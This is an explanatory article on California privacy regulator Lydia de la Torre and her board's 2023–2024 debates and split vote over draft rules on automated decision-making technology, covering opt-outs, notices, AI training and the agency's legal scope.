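# Lydia de la Torre on California's draft rules for automated decision-making

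## What was California's privacy agency drafting, and what was de la Torre's part in it?

Lydia de la Torre is a privacy lawyer and law teacher who sat on the first board of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), the state body that writes and enforces rules under California's main privacy law. In late 2023 and early 2024 the agency put out two drafts of rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which is roughly software that uses personal information to make decisions about people or to help a human make them. On 8 March 2024 the board voted 3–2 to move the second draft closer to a formal proposal, with de la Torre and Alastair Mactaggart voting against.

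### The agency and its board

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) covers companies that do business in California, wherever their offices are, once they pass certain thresholds, such as $25 million in yearly revenue. In November 2020 voters passed Proposition 24, a ballot initiative that amended the CCPA and created the agency to run it.

Five part-time members govern the agency. The California Attorney General's press release *California Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments* (17 March 2021) lists the first five and who chose them. The Governor picked John Christopher Thompson and, as chair, Jennifer Urban, a law professor at Berkeley. The Attorney General picked Angela Sierra, and the Speaker of the Assembly picked Vinhcent Le, an attorney who worked on algorithmic bias at the Greenlining Institute, an advocacy group. Toni Atkins, the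 President pro Tempore of the state Senate, picked de la Torre. By December 2023 Mactaggart and Jeffrey Worthe had replaced Thompson and Sierra. Ashkan Soltani ran the staff as executive director, and Philip Laird was general counsel.

De la Torre had a background in European data law before joining the board. In an interview, *Spotlight on Professor Lydia De La Torre* (Mitchell, 2024), de la Torre described growing up in Spain, taking a law degree in Madrid in 1995 and joining Arthur Andersen's law firm arm the next year. Spain had passed a statute on computerized personal data in 1992, before the European Union's first directive on the subject. De la Torre summed up the statute's purpose as "limiting how computers are allowed to 'think' about us humans". In California, de la Torre taught privacy law at Santa Clara University from 2017 and advised clients at the law firm Squire Patton Boggs,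 leaving the firm to join the board. The 2021 press release highlighted de la Torre's expertise in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's current data law.

De la Torre also had a tie to the CCPA itself. Mitchell notes that during the Proposition 24 campaign, she served on the advisory board of Californians for Consumer Privacy, Mactaggart's group, which was behind the measure.

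### One sentence of statute

A California agency can make rules only on subjects that a statute authorizes it to regulate. Lawyers call this power a delegation, and a court can strike down a rule that goes beyond it. In early 2024, the delegation on ADMT was in section 1798.185(a)(16) of the Civil Code, now numbered (a)(15).

The CPPA's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023), which the board took up that December, includes the agency's short mandate in full near the front. The agency must issue regulations "governing access and opt-out rights" for businesses' use of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), "including profiling". Profiling means automated processing of personal information to evaluate or predict a person's characteristics or behavior, such as health, reliability or performance at work. When a consumer asks for access, the business must give "meaningful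 information about the logic involved" and describe the likely outcome for that consumer.

That is the full text, and it doesn't define ADMT, list the covered uses or include any exceptions. The National Law Review (2023) called the scope of the opt-out "murky" because the CCPA leaves the agency to write these terms. Most of the board's later arguments were about what those terms should be.

### Three duties, and one job applicant

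Staff based three duties on the delegation. The CPPA's *Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2023), the slide deck for the December meeting, lists them as a pre-use notice, an opt-out right and an access right. The delegation mentions only the last two. Staff added the notice so that consumers could decide whether to opt out or go ahead.

Suppose an employer runs every application for a warehouse job through software that gives each applicant a compatibility score, and a recruiter relies on the score in deciding whom to hire. The CPPA's *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024), the text before the board in March, includes an almost identical example. It treats hiring as a "significant decision", along with decisions on matters such as housing, credit, insurance, education and health care.

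The employer must show the applicant a prominent, plain-language **pre-use notice** before the software processes the application. The notice must state the specific purpose; "to improve our services" is too vague. It must also explain how to opt out (or which exception the employer is relying on), how to ask for access later, and that the employer may not retaliate against anyone who uses these rights. The employer can use a link to provide further detail on the software's logic, the key parameters that affect the score, and the recruiter's role.

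The applicant can opt out of the software's use. The employer must offer at least two ways to opt out, and a cookie banner does not count. If the applicant opts out before the software is used, the employer may not run it on that application. If the applicant opts out afterwards, the employer has 15 business days to stop, may not use or keep the information it has already processed with the software, and must pass the instruction on to its contractors.

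Under either of two exceptions, this employer could score every applicant with the software without offering an opt-out. It could let rejected applicants appeal to a qualified human with the authority to overturn the decision. Or it could show that it needs the software to judge ability to do the job, uses it for nothing else, and has tested it to make sure it works as intended and does not discriminate.

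The **access right** lets the applicant ask what happened after the decision is made. Once the employer has verified the applicant's identity, it has 45 calendar days from the request to explain the score, the role that the score and any human played in the decision, and how the logic and key parameters applied to this applicant.

The applicant would have to think to ask, though. The March draft required businesses to tell people about their right of access after certain adverse decisions, such as a dismissal or the denial of a loan, but not after rejecting a job application. The December draft had included job rejections among its examples of such decisions.

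### How a draft becomes a rule

Outsiders often misread where these drafts stood, and Laird opened the March discussion by trying to clear that up. The CPPA's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2024) has his and Soltani's account of the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The agency invites early comments and circulates preliminary drafts. No law fixes how long this lasts.
2. The board votes to have staff prepare the formal papers. These include a statement of reasons for each provision and an economic analysis, which the state's Department of Finance has up to 60 days to review.
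3. The whole package returns to the board, which votes a second time on whether to open formal rulemaking.
4. The agency publishes a notice, and the public has at least 45 days to comment. From then on the agency has one year to finish.
5. The board can add, cut or rewrite provisions in light of the comments, and then votes to adopt.
6. The Office of Administrative Law, a separate state body, checks the rules against the statute and the required procedure before they take effect.

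The March 2024 vote was part of step 2, before the official comment period and the adoption of any rule. Staff hoped to bring the package back in July 2024 and finish in 2025. The agency could still change the text after step 2, but Soltani guessed that changes large enough to disrupt the economic analysis would add another four months.

### From the call for comments to the March text

When the first board took office, the law firm Kelley Drye listed 1 July 2022 as the deadline for the final regulations that Proposition 24 required. The agency's first ADMT draft appeared almost seventeen months after that date.

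Work had started in September 2021 with an invitation for preliminary comments, which Soltani credited particularly to Urban and de la Torre. He recalled that the agency received about 1,500 pages. In 2022 it held two days of public sessions over Zoom, one of them entirely on automated decision-making. It then worked on a first set of CCPA rules that did not cover automated decision-making technology (ADMT). In spring 2023 it asked for comments again, this time on cybersecurity audits, ADMT and risk assessments, in which a business weighs in writing the privacy risks and benefits of what it does with personal information. Soltani attributed about 90% of all the comments to lobbying and advocacy groups, many of them from industry. The privacy group EPIC alone filed five times between November 2021 and March 2023.

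The board saw draft rules on cybersecurity audits and the CPPA's *Draft Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023) in September 2023. The ADMT draft came out in late November and went to the board on 8 December. At that meeting, JD Supra reported, the board advanced only the cybersecurity rules and sent the others back to staff. Revised drafts were out by February 2024, according to the National Law Review's *CPPA Board Holds Meeting on Revised Draft Regulations for Risk Assessment* (2024), and the board debated them on 8 March. Risk assessments and ADMT were now in one document.

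Staff changed a good deal between the two meetings besides the definition of ADMT:

| | Draft of December 2023 | Draft of March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those with "legal or similarly significant effects" | "Significant decisions", with hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal spelled out |
| Profiling covered | Workers, job applicants and students; people in public places; behavioral advertising and under-16s as options for the board | Workers, applicants, students and people in public places, if through systematic observation; behavioral advertising |
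| Training of ADMT on personal information | An option for the board | Covered, if the technology is capable of any of four listed uses, such as significant decisions or deepfakes |
| Exceptions to the opt-out | Security, fraud prevention and safety; a requested good or service with no reasonable alternative | Security, fraud prevention and safety; human appeal; tested tools for admissions, hiring, assigning work, pay, and profiling at work or school |
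| No exceptions for | Behavioral advertising | Behavioral advertising and training |
| Testing of the technology | Business must disclose whether it tested, and the result | No such disclosure; testing becomes a condition of several exceptions |

The revised draft gave businesses exceptions tailored to each use, which staff said the board had asked for in December. But it also added behavioral advertising and training, which had been only options for discussion, and let consumers refuse them in every case. Behavioral advertising here included ads based on a person's activity on a business's own services, not only activity tracked across other companies.

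### Whose draft was it?

California's open-meeting law stops board members from working out a text among themselves between public meetings, so the board gave the new rules to a subcommittee of two, de la Torre and Le, who could work with staff directly. In March 2024, Urban estimated that they had spent two years on the rules.

Readers might naturally conclude from the agency's publicity that de la Torre helped write the ADMT rules and then voted against them. The CPPA's *A New Landmark for Consumer Control Over Their Personal Information* (2023), which announced the first ADMT draft on 27 November 2023, described Le as a member of "the New Rules Subcommittee that drafted the proposed regulations".

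De la Torre gave a different account near the start of the 8 December meeting, before the board had debated any of the texts. According to the CPPA's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2023), de la Torre explained that the three sets of rules were at different stages. The subcommittee had finished with the cybersecurity rules and handed them to staff. It still held the risk assessment rules, which it had revised after the September meeting. De la Torre said the ADMT text was "actually a staff draft. It's not a subcommittee draft yet", and had gone to the board in that state to save time.

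The documents support this. The companion document on risk assessments is titled CPPA's *New Rules Subcommittee Revised Draft Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023), while the cover of the ADMT draft does not mention the subcommittee. Laird made the same distinction when he introduced the December item, saying that the subcommittee would present the risk assessment rules and staff would present the ADMT framework. The subcommittee did have some influence on the ADMT draft, since it labels behavioral advertising a "subcommittee option" for the board to discuss. So the announcement was imprecise about who had drafted what, but it was right that the subcommittee was involved.

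According to de la Torre, the ADMT text never went back to the subcommittee for approval. In December the board told staff to revise it, which led to the March version. When Urban remarked in March that de la Torre and Le had worked on the rules with staff for years, de la Torre objected that the text "didn't come out of subcommittee with subcommittee approval", and added, "We worked on it, but actually what was presented didn't have my—". Le interrupted her, and Urban moved the discussion on.

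## What did de la Torre say about the definition, notices and opt-outs?

In December 2023, three months before the vote, de la Torre told the board how she would redesign the opt-out right. She complained that the staff draft let people refuse almost any software and then removed much of that right through exceptions. She wanted a few narrow rights with names the public would understand. In March 2024, she mostly questioned individual provisions.

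### A right to refuse "intrusive profiling"

The December draft let employees, contractors, job applicants and students opt out when a business profiled them. According to the CPPA's December transcript, de la Torre supported letting these people refuse intrusive surveillance. She didn't think the agency should get involved in hiring, promotion or dismissal without such surveillance, since other state agencies were already working on fairness there. As an example, she said she takes the roll at every class she teaches, and attendance affects the grade. She could do it on paper, but the university's course software is quicker. If a technology is efficient, transparent and fair, she said, she wasn't sure anyone needed a right to opt out of it.

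She then asked staff for an example of profiling at work or school that was not intrusive but still deserved an opt-out. Neelofer Shaikh, one of the two staff attorneys presenting the draft, described a job interview in which software reads the applicant's emotions to analyze personality. De la Torre said this was intrusive and that she supported an opt-out from it. Shaikh listed the draft's examples, such as keystroke trackers, location trackers and facial recognition, which de la Torre also considered intrusive. Urban suggested schools that track students to help those at risk of dropping out, but thought people might see that as intrusive too. De la Torre said she could not think of a non-intrusive case that worried her.

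De la Torre gave several reasons for limiting the opt-out right to the uses that raised concern. She argued that broad exceptions let businesses interpret their own obligations. She also thought the draft reversed the burden of proof by making businesses justify software that was usually just efficient. One of the draft's exceptions, for goods and services that a consumer had requested, would not help employers or schools, because workers and students don't request a service.

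Her last reason was about language. She thought the CCPA's right to opt out of the "sale" of personal information had worked because people know what a sale is. If a business had to offer customers an opt-out from "intrusive profiling", it might drop the practice to avoid the label.

De la Torre also doubted that individual rights make a system fair, and thought risk assessments were a better tool for that. She compared the American attachment to individual rights with the right to bear arms, which has downsides for everybody, and wondered whether she saw this differently because she grew up in Europe. She still wanted people to have a right to human intervention.

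Shaikh replied that the statute defines neither "intrusive" nor "surveillance", and that state law requires rules to be clear. Defining those words would involve the same line-drawing as the existing thresholds and exceptions. This was a good objection, and de la Torre only partly answered it. She named two marks of intrusiveness, a lack of transparency and a lack of human intervention, but offered no wording, which she had expected to write in a subcommittee draft. Instead the board voted 5–0, on her own motion, to give the text to staff. The March draft kept the broad right with exceptions, although the "systematic observation" condition narrowed it somewhat.

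Mactaggart went further than de la Torre in December. He would have removed the workplace provision, arguing that employees should know about monitoring but not be able to refuse it.

### The definition and a spreadsheet of grades

The 2023 definition of ADMT, which JD Supra quoted in full, covered any system, software or process that handles personal information and uses computation to make or execute a decision "or facilitate human decisionmaking". It expressly included profiling.

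De la Torre read the definition aloud while the board was discussing risk assessments. She said that, as written, it would make any use of technology to make decisions trigger a risk assessment and potentially an opt-out. She thought this could be fixed by either tightening the definition or keeping it and lightening the duties attached to it. Mactaggart said he was more or less indifferent between the two. Shaikh recommended keeping the definition largely intact until businesses had commented.

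De la Torre generally supported the draft's list of important decisions but found the word "opportunity" unclear. She worried that "independent contracting opportunities" might cover a business choosing between proposals from several firms.

By March staff had narrowed the definition of ADMT. In the CPPA's March transcript Kristen Anderson, the other staff attorney, explained that technology now counted if it executed a decision, replaced human decision-making, or *substantially* facilitated it. Substantially facilitating a decision meant that a human used the output as a key factor. A recruiter who relies mainly on a software score would be using ADMT, but one who gives the score little weight would not.

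The new text also excluded everyday tools such as web hosting, calculators, databases and spreadsheets, as long as they did none of those three things. It included a warning against using the exclusion to get around the rules. For example, a business that uses spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to terminate is using ADMT.

That example confused de la Torre, who uses a spreadsheet to grade students. Graded work counts for 70% and participation for 30%. A student with 80 for graded work and 90 for participation would get 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 90 = 83, which might be a B. She asked whether this made the spreadsheet ADMT, since the result "literally drives my decision".

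Read literally, the draft probably covered the teacher's spreadsheet. A spreadsheet loses its exclusion once its output becomes a key factor in a human's decision, and here the output, 83, is the only factor. Urban disagreed, saying that the teacher's standard drives the decision and "the spreadsheet is just doing the math". That view is natural but hard to reconcile with the draft's own example of an employer choosing whom to fire, since the employer could also say that it had set the standard and left the math to the spreadsheet.

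Even so, the teacher would probably have no duties to the students, because the duties applied only to certain uses of ADMT. One was making significant decisions, which in education meant admission, the award of credentials such as diplomas, suspension and expulsion, but not course grades. The other use that might cover the teacher was profiling at school through systematic observation, which the draft defined as "methodical and regular or continuous observation". Marking participation at every class might fit that definition, but staff gave Wi-Fi and location trackers as examples, and a grade book is very different from those.

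Le also thought de la Torre would not meet the threshold, though he didn't say which threshold he meant. He defended the example because a business could build an entire machine learning system in Excel and escape rules that would apply if it had bought the same system. De la Torre said they were "saying the same thing" and asked for text that referred to a complex formula. Le seemed to agree.

However, a rule limited to complex formulas, as she proposed, might not cover a manager who scores employees 70% on sales and 30% on attendance, then dismisses the two with the lowest scores. The March text does cover this manager. The formula is as simple as the one for grades, but the decision is more important, and the draft already dealt with the importance of decisions elsewhere.

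### Did it cover all software?

Mactaggart called the spreadsheet exchange "the crux of it". He had argued in December that the definition covered practically any software, and he thought the March version was little better. He said the draft treated people getting information from software and then making decisions as automated decision-making, even if a loan officer spent a long time on the file. He wanted the rules to focus on machines deciding without human input or review.

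Urban and Le answered that the decision also had to be significant. Mactaggart replied that housing, finance, education, jobs and health care were the economy. Le said those were the areas where Californians most needed stronger rights. Mactaggart then gave the example of a credit report that a lender uses as a key factor. Shaikh pointed out that the CCPA exempts information subject to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit reports.

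"All software" was an exaggeration, but Mactaggart was right that a decision could fall within the definition even if a person carefully reviewed it. De la Torre said less about this in March, though she corrected Le twice. She pointed out that the duties applied to more than significant decisions, and that a business below the $25 million revenue threshold could still fall under the law because of the number of records it held.

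Others found the new definition too narrow. Le himself called "substantially facilitate" a potential loophole, because companies could claim their technology didn't. He suggested a rule of thumb under which a tool would count if, say, four-fifths of decisions matched its output. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, a consumer group, told the board that companies often describe such tools as merely assisting, even when that isn't accurate.

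### Notices as wallpaper

De la Torre's main objection to the pre-use notices was that, if the rules were very broad, businesses would have to send so many notices that people would stop noticing which systems were risky. She asked, "are they going to become wallpaper?" and compared them to warning labels that are now everywhere and that she no longer reads. Mactaggart added "65", a reference to Proposition 65, California's law on warnings about harmful chemicals.

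Nobody on the board or the staff answered this, and Urban went back to asking Mactaggart how he would fix the definition. The draft's exceptions applied only to the opt-out, so a business relying on one still had to send the notice. The usual reply to complaints about breadth, that the draft had generous exceptions, would therefore not have worked here. Staff had eased the notice requirement somewhat by letting businesses combine several uses in one notice, but someone who deals with 40 companies could still get 40 notices.

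The best counterargument came from Bruno O'Neal of the California Nurses Association, who said in public comment that nurses use such notices to organize and to bargain over technology at work. So a notice can be useful even if most recipients ignore it, as long as a union reads it. This argument applies better to employees than to shoppers, who seldom have anyone to read notices for them.

De la Torre said almost nothing about the access right in these debates. Mactaggart raised a concern about explaining denials to people. In December he imagined an employer with 10,000 résumés having to notify 9,999 rejected applicants and keep their information in case they asked why.

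### Which opt-outs had exceptions?

Le thought the human-appeal exception largely met Mactaggart's concern about breadth, since a business could offer appeals instead of an opt-out. De la Torre pointed out that, on the staff's chart, human appeal applied to only two of the six situations with an opt-out. Her count fits the exceptions that staff described, if one splits significant decisions into two groups:

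| Use of ADMT | Human appeal | Evaluation | Security, fraud prevention or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission, hiring, assigning work, pay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other significant decisions, such as dismissal or housing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Profiling at work or school | No | Yes | Yes |
| Profiling in public places | No | No | Yes |
| Behavioral advertising | No | No | No |
| Training ADMT | No | No | No |

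The evaluation exception covers tested tools. Staff had in mind an employer screening thousands of résumés for a job that starts the same day, when opt-outs might not be feasible.

De la Torre was right about the chart, and her point limits Le's argument. The human appeal exception could answer Mactaggart's concern about significant decisions, but it didn't cover businesses that profiled people in public or trained a model. De la Torre didn't ask staff to extend it to these uses, and it's not obvious how that would work, since there may be no decision to appeal.

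The next speech in the transcript appears under Mactaggart's name, but it was almost certainly Le's, since the speaker answers Mactaggart and continues Le's argument. He said the exceptions "swallow a lot of the opt-outs". He expected businesses to choose human appeals over opt-outs and thought the agency should encourage that.

### Europe, Colorado and advertising

Mactaggart wanted California to stay closer to the GDPR and Colorado's rules. Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based *solely* on automated processing. Mactaggart accepted that businesses might use the word "solely" to get around the rule, and thought Colorado's approach was better. Colorado lets people opt out of profiling used for decisions with such effects, but a business can refuse if a human is involved in the decision.

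Suppose a landlord uses software to score rental applications, reads each application, and treats the score as a key factor. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply because the decision is not solely automated. The Colorado rule would let the landlord refuse an opt-out, while California's March draft would require the landlord to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a qualified human.

Le considered the California and Colorado approaches quite similar. Mactaggart said Colorado did not cover decisions involving people at all. Le replied that it did, and that the business could deny the opt-out but still had to provide information. Le also mentioned a difference in timing, since a human takes part before the decision in Colorado, while California's exception offered human involvement afterwards, to people who appealed.

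De la Torre said she did not believe Colorado addressed AI training, profiling for behavioral advertising, public profiling, or profiling at work or school. (The transcript has "cannot believe", probably an error for "don't believe".) She agreed that workers needed protection, though this was outside Colorado's scope.

Shaikh took the remark as possible criticism of the draft. She explained that California's delegation was broader than Colorado's law, and apologized in case staff had misheard the board's wishes in December. De la Torre replied that she had not been addressing whether the rules should include these uses, only saying that California could not align with Colorado on subjects Colorado had not ruled on. Later, when Le said that Californians should not have lesser rights than people in Colorado, de la Torre agreed "100%".

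This exchange therefore doesn't show that de la Torre opposed the advertising opt-out. Mactaggart supported it outright, and in December called himself "a big fan" of including behavioral advertising. The opposition came from business groups. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the draft covered even ads businesses show to their own customers.

### Thinking with data and acting with data

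De la Torre took a clearer position on AI training. The March draft's training opt-out depended on what the technology was capable of, so it could cover a business that didn't use the technology to decide anything about the person.

She objected that there is "a very clear difference between thinking with data and acting with data". Training a hiring model on old applications would be thinking, and using the model to reject an applicant would be acting. She warned that developers who lacked enough data might build systems that were biased in practice. She also thought the distinction was important for California as a center of innovation. Business groups made similar arguments at both meetings. For example, Robbie Abelon of the California Asian Chamber of Commerce called training low-risk as long as the state regulated how companies used the AI.

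Le had supported adding the training provision but said he was "not wedded to it". His reasons for keeping an opt-out were that people might find it undignified to have their information inside a generative AI system, and that such systems had leaked text from their training data. He partly agreed with de la Torre about bias, saying that one person's opt-out would hardly change a dataset, but millions could make a system less accurate, especially if they came from a single demographic group. He wanted public comment on whether this would really harm innovation.

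The leaks are a problem for de la Torre's distinction because a model that repeats someone's private text can harm that person even if nobody uses the model to make a decision. Her worry about bias depends on how many people would opt out and whether they would differ from those who stayed in. Neither she nor Le had figures on either question.

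## Why did de la Torre vote against advancing the rules in March 2024?

De la Torre voted no mainly because she thought the drafts might go beyond what the CCPA lets the agency regulate, and that a board split 3–2, with Mactaggart in the minority, would struggle to defend them in court. She also wanted to hear from the governor's office first and worried that staff would have to do the paperwork twice.

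### Two motions

Urban first put everything into a single motion. Mactaggart asked to separate out a set of updates to the agency's existing CCPA rules, which he supported, so the board voted twice. The CPPA's March transcript gives these results:

| Staff may prepare the rulemaking papers for | Moved by | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates to existing rules | Mactaggart | All five members | None |
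| Draft rules on ADMT and risk assessments | Le | Urban, Le, Worthe | De la Torre, Mactaggart |

The second motion authorized staff to take the two drafts "up through commencement of the 45 day public comment period". It did not adopt any rules, and the board still had to vote again before the comment period could open, as Inside Privacy's *California Privacy Protection Agency Takes Next Step* (2024) noted.

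The motion also included a change that Le had asked for. Businesses would file a short version of each risk assessment with the agency, and Le wanted it to list the safeguards they had put in place. De la Torre called this reasonable.

The motion covered both the ADMT and risk assessment rules, so board members couldn't vote for one and against the other. De la Torre had told the board in December that risk assessments were a better tool than individual rights, so her vote against the motion doesn't show that she opposed risk assessments in principle.

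She had also spoken well of the ADMT framework. In the interview with Mitchell, which took place after the first ADMT draft came out but before the vote, de la Torre expected the text to change but confidently predicted that the final rules would "take a step forward". (She also said there that the New Rules Subcommittee had released the draft. This fits poorly with her telling the board that it was a staff draft.)

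### The limits of the delegation

In a short statement after the public comments, de la Torre said she had to vote against something she had worked on for three years. An artist and an advocate for artists had just described what AI was doing to artists' work, and de la Torre mentioned her 14-year-old daughter, who wants to be an artist and fears for her career. But the agency's delegated authority was too limited to address all of this. If the agency exceeded that authority, she said, it would face long litigation and could lose the rules and "potentially the delegation that was given to us by voters". She wanted the agency to succeed with rules inside its scope, then ask the legislature for more power.

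De la Torre didn't explain how the agency could lose the delegation itself. A court that strikes down a rule normally leaves the statute in place, but it could read the delegation narrowly, which would limit later rules too.

She also didn't say which provisions went too far. She relied mostly on Mactaggart and on law firms and other commenters who had told the board that the drafts were out of scope. The CCPA calls for risk assessments from businesses whose processing presents a "significant risk" to consumers' privacy or security. Mactaggart thought the draft would require one from every covered business, since it treated any use of ADMT for a significant decision as such a risk. He also argued that the wording of the ADMT delegation came from the GDPR, which limits its rule to solely automated decisions.

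De la Torre supported him on risk assessments. Shaikh had said that Colorado required them for similar profiling whether or not a human was involved. De la Torre answered that Colorado's statute required them only where the profiling carried certain risks. The Colorado rule that Shaikh read out lists these risks, including unfair or deceptive treatment, unlawful disparate impact, and financial or physical injury. So de la Torre was right that Colorado had a limit that the California draft lacked, though it is a loose one because the list ends with "other substantial injury".

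Le said he thought the drafts were within scope, and that many of the organizations saying otherwise had a vested interest. He said this in case the transcript ever came up in court. Laird, the agency's general counsel, agreed.

On automated decision-making technology, the statute's text probably supports the agency, since the delegation doesn't use the word "solely" or limit the rules to significant decisions. If the drafters borrowed from the GDPR and left those limits out, they may have wanted a broader rule. Mactaggart's point about risk assessments is stronger, because the statute includes the words "significant risk." Le answered that using someone's data to make an inaccurate or biased decision about them is itself a risk to their privacy.

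The threat of litigation was real, as the board spent part of that day in closed session on a lawsuit by the California Chamber of Commerce. According to the National Law Review, a trial court had delayed enforcement of the agency's earlier rules before an appeals court reversed the order. But that dispute was about timing, so it doesn't help much in predicting how a challenge to the scope of the new rules would go.

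### Does the author's reading count for more?

De la Torre said she would find it very hard to support any view of the agency's scope that Mactaggart did not fully share, "because he literally wrote the law". She expected a lawsuit and thought the agency would need five votes, including his, to defend itself well. She said his group, Californians for Consumer Privacy, would probably be involved in it.

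Mactaggart replied, "I don't think I'm that special." Le said all votes were equal, and that if the board narrowed the scope, he might not vote for it. De la Torre agreed that the votes were equal but said the board could not ignore a fact.

Her argument is weak as a claim about what the law means, because voters enacted Proposition 24 and California courts generally look to the voters' intent rather than a drafter's private intent. A drafter can still be a useful witness to how the wording came about. Earlier in the meeting, for example, Mactaggart recalled a fight in 2018 over whether a security exception should include the words "prevent" and "investigate", a specific account that others can check. But his claim that the ADMT definition was too broad rested on the text and on comparisons with Europe and Colorado, an argument any lawyer could make.

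De la Torre had disagreed with the law's backers before. She told Mitchell that she did not support the 2017 version of the initiative, because its access rights were too limited and its right to sue was too broad. She began to support it after it was amended in 2018.

Her argument is stronger as a prediction about litigation. A challenger would be glad to quote the law's main sponsor saying the agency had gone too far. Consumer Watchdog's *Are Draft AI Regs Too Strong or Too Weak?* opened with the same contrast between Mactaggart's campaign for Proposition 24 and his vote against rules implementing it. But a challenger could also quote de la Torre's own warnings. Le's reply also showed that changes that won Mactaggart's vote might lose Le's.

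Worthe agreed that someone would sue whatever the text said, but he thought de la Torre should worry about unanimity when the board voted to adopt the rules, not when it asked staff to prepare papers. The board eventually adopted them 5–0 (EPIC, 2025), though only after weakening them.

Mactaggart's position clearly affected de la Torre's vote. She pointed out that the roll call would start with her and asked the others how they were leaning. After Mactaggart said he would not support the drafts, she said that what she had just heard inclined her not to either. She called it "extremely unwise" to go ahead with two votes against. IAPP's *After contentious meeting CPPA moves AI rules forward*, a report from an association of privacy professionals, described her as "backing Mactaggart". That description is fair but incomplete, because her closing statement was about the delegation and did not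 mention him.

### The governor's order

Laird had forwarded the board an email claiming the draft rules conflicted with Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order on AI. De la Torre asked what analysis staff had done. Laird said he saw no inconsistency, and she pressed him for something more concrete.

Le, who had worked with the governor's office to carry out the order, said it was mostly about how state agencies should use generative AI, while the draft rules covered private businesses. He saw no direct conflict but thought it was fair to ask whether the rules would harm innovation.

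De la Torre said she had not read Newsom's order. She had read President Biden's, and argued that such orders show what policies an administration wants even when they bind only the government. This is a reasonable point about politics, but without reading Newsom's order she could not say where it and the drafts might differ.

De la Torre wanted the governor's office to respond to the actual text. Laird said the agency had briefed the office, even on the new version, but had received no comments. He promised to try again but said he couldn't make the office respond. Worthe offered to help and asked why the governor's office couldn't give its feedback along with everyone else over the following months.

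Julian Canete of the California Hispanic Chambers of Commerce praised de la Torre for raising the issue. Her political instinct was sound, since Newsom later joined the critics of the rules, according to LAist. But his criticism doesn't show that the March draft conflicted with his order.

### Two months and a subcommittee

De la Torre proposed delaying the vote by two months so that a subcommittee including Mactaggart, and perhaps Worthe, could seek comments from the governor's office and work through the rules' scope with staff. She could not join the subcommittee because she hoped to have left the board by then. When no one supported the delay, she suggested letting staff start on the updates to existing rules and holding back the rest.

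De la Torre had wanted something like this for years. In Mitchell's interview, she called for a permanent subcommittee to direct changes to the regulations, arguing that the board cannot delegate its responsibility for them.

De la Torre wanted a delay partly to protect staff time, since major changes in July could mean redoing the papers and losing the four months Soltani had estimated. A guaranteed two-month delay would save time overall only if major changes were more likely than not and the delay would prevent them. De la Torre was more concerned about wasted work than about the calendar, but staff themselves preferred to start. Urban added that they could set the papers aside if the text began to change.

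The majority also doubted that two months would settle anything. Worthe noted that the board had had the same argument in December. Urban said that "extra time is not as valuable as extra information". Le said more time would not change anyone's mind, but formal comments with better wording could change his.

De la Torre replied that the board already had the information, since commenters kept saying that the rules were out of scope. Business groups did say this, but only five of the 16 people who commented on the drafts that afternoon spoke for business. The other eleven, from unions, consumer and privacy groups, and the arts, mostly wanted stronger protections. Few of them discussed the delegation, so their comments don't rebut her legal point, but they suggest that narrowing the rules would have brought complaints from those groups.

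### The dispute over section 7002

Urban said a subcommittee was unnecessary because Mactaggart could talk to staff individually. The CPPA's January transcript shows that members were already doing this, as Soltani reported that nearly all of them had sent feedback on the drafts. Mactaggart said in March that he had not talked to anyone since December.

De la Torre distrusted these private talks because of a disagreement, raised that morning, over section 7002 of the existing rules. The section deals with use limitation, the principle that a business can't collect data for one purpose and then freely use it for another. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists factors for deciding whether a new purpose is close enough to the old one, including the possible consequences for the person and the safeguards in place. If the new purpose is too remote, the business generally needs consent. De la Torre said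 Colorado had copied this test, while California had put consequences and safeguards in a different test, for whether a use is necessary and proportionate.

Suppose a pharmacy's app stores customers' orders so the pharmacy can deliver them. The pharmacy now wants to use the orders to plan routes, in a way that would show drivers what medicine each household takes. Under de la Torre's version, the harm to customers would help determine whether the pharmacy must ask their permission, whereas under the existing rule it helps determine whether the use is proportionate.

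Lisa Kim, a senior lawyer on the staff, said the change was unnecessary because businesses must apply the proportionality test to every use anyway. De la Torre answered that a business that fails the use-limitation test has to get consent, while one that fails the proportionality test only risks enforcement. She considered consent the stronger protection.

That isn't obvious. According to Kim, the proportionality test applies even when a customer has consented, so it could stop the pharmacy's plan. But a request for consent reaches the customer directly, while enforcement depends on the agency finding out.

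De la Torre was angrier about how staff had handled the matter. She said she had raised it with them for two and a half years and they had repeatedly blamed a lack of resources. Kim now told the board that she "fundamentally" disagreed and thought California's test already matched Colorado's and the GDPR's. De la Torre said the agency should have been more open about its reasons, "because it was clearly not resources". Later, arguing for the subcommittee, she said she wouldn't want other members to go through the same thing.

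Her complaint had some basis. Kim first said that the board had let staff choose priorities according to their resources, before setting out the legal disagreement. But both explanations could be true, and Kim believed that staff had already sent the board a memo explaining how section 7002 worked. Mactaggart asked de la Torre to write a short explanation of her own, but she was reluctant to spend personal time on it when she was about to leave. She still voted for the updates with the test unchanged.

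### Leaving the board

Brice (2024) reported in *Lydia de la Torre stepping down from California privacy agency board* that de la Torre announced her plan to leave on 12 January, eight weeks before the vote, so the vote was not the reason for her decision. She also mentioned the plan several times during the March meeting.

The exact date of her departure is less clear. IAPP's *New member of the CPPA Board appointed* states that her three-year term ended in March 2024 and that the state Senate Rules Committee chose Drew Liebert, a former chief of staff to the Senate majority leader, to replace her. The California Privacy Protection Agency board's resolution thanking her, *In Recognition and Appreciation of Distinguished Service by Lydia de la Torre* (2024), is dated 4 October.

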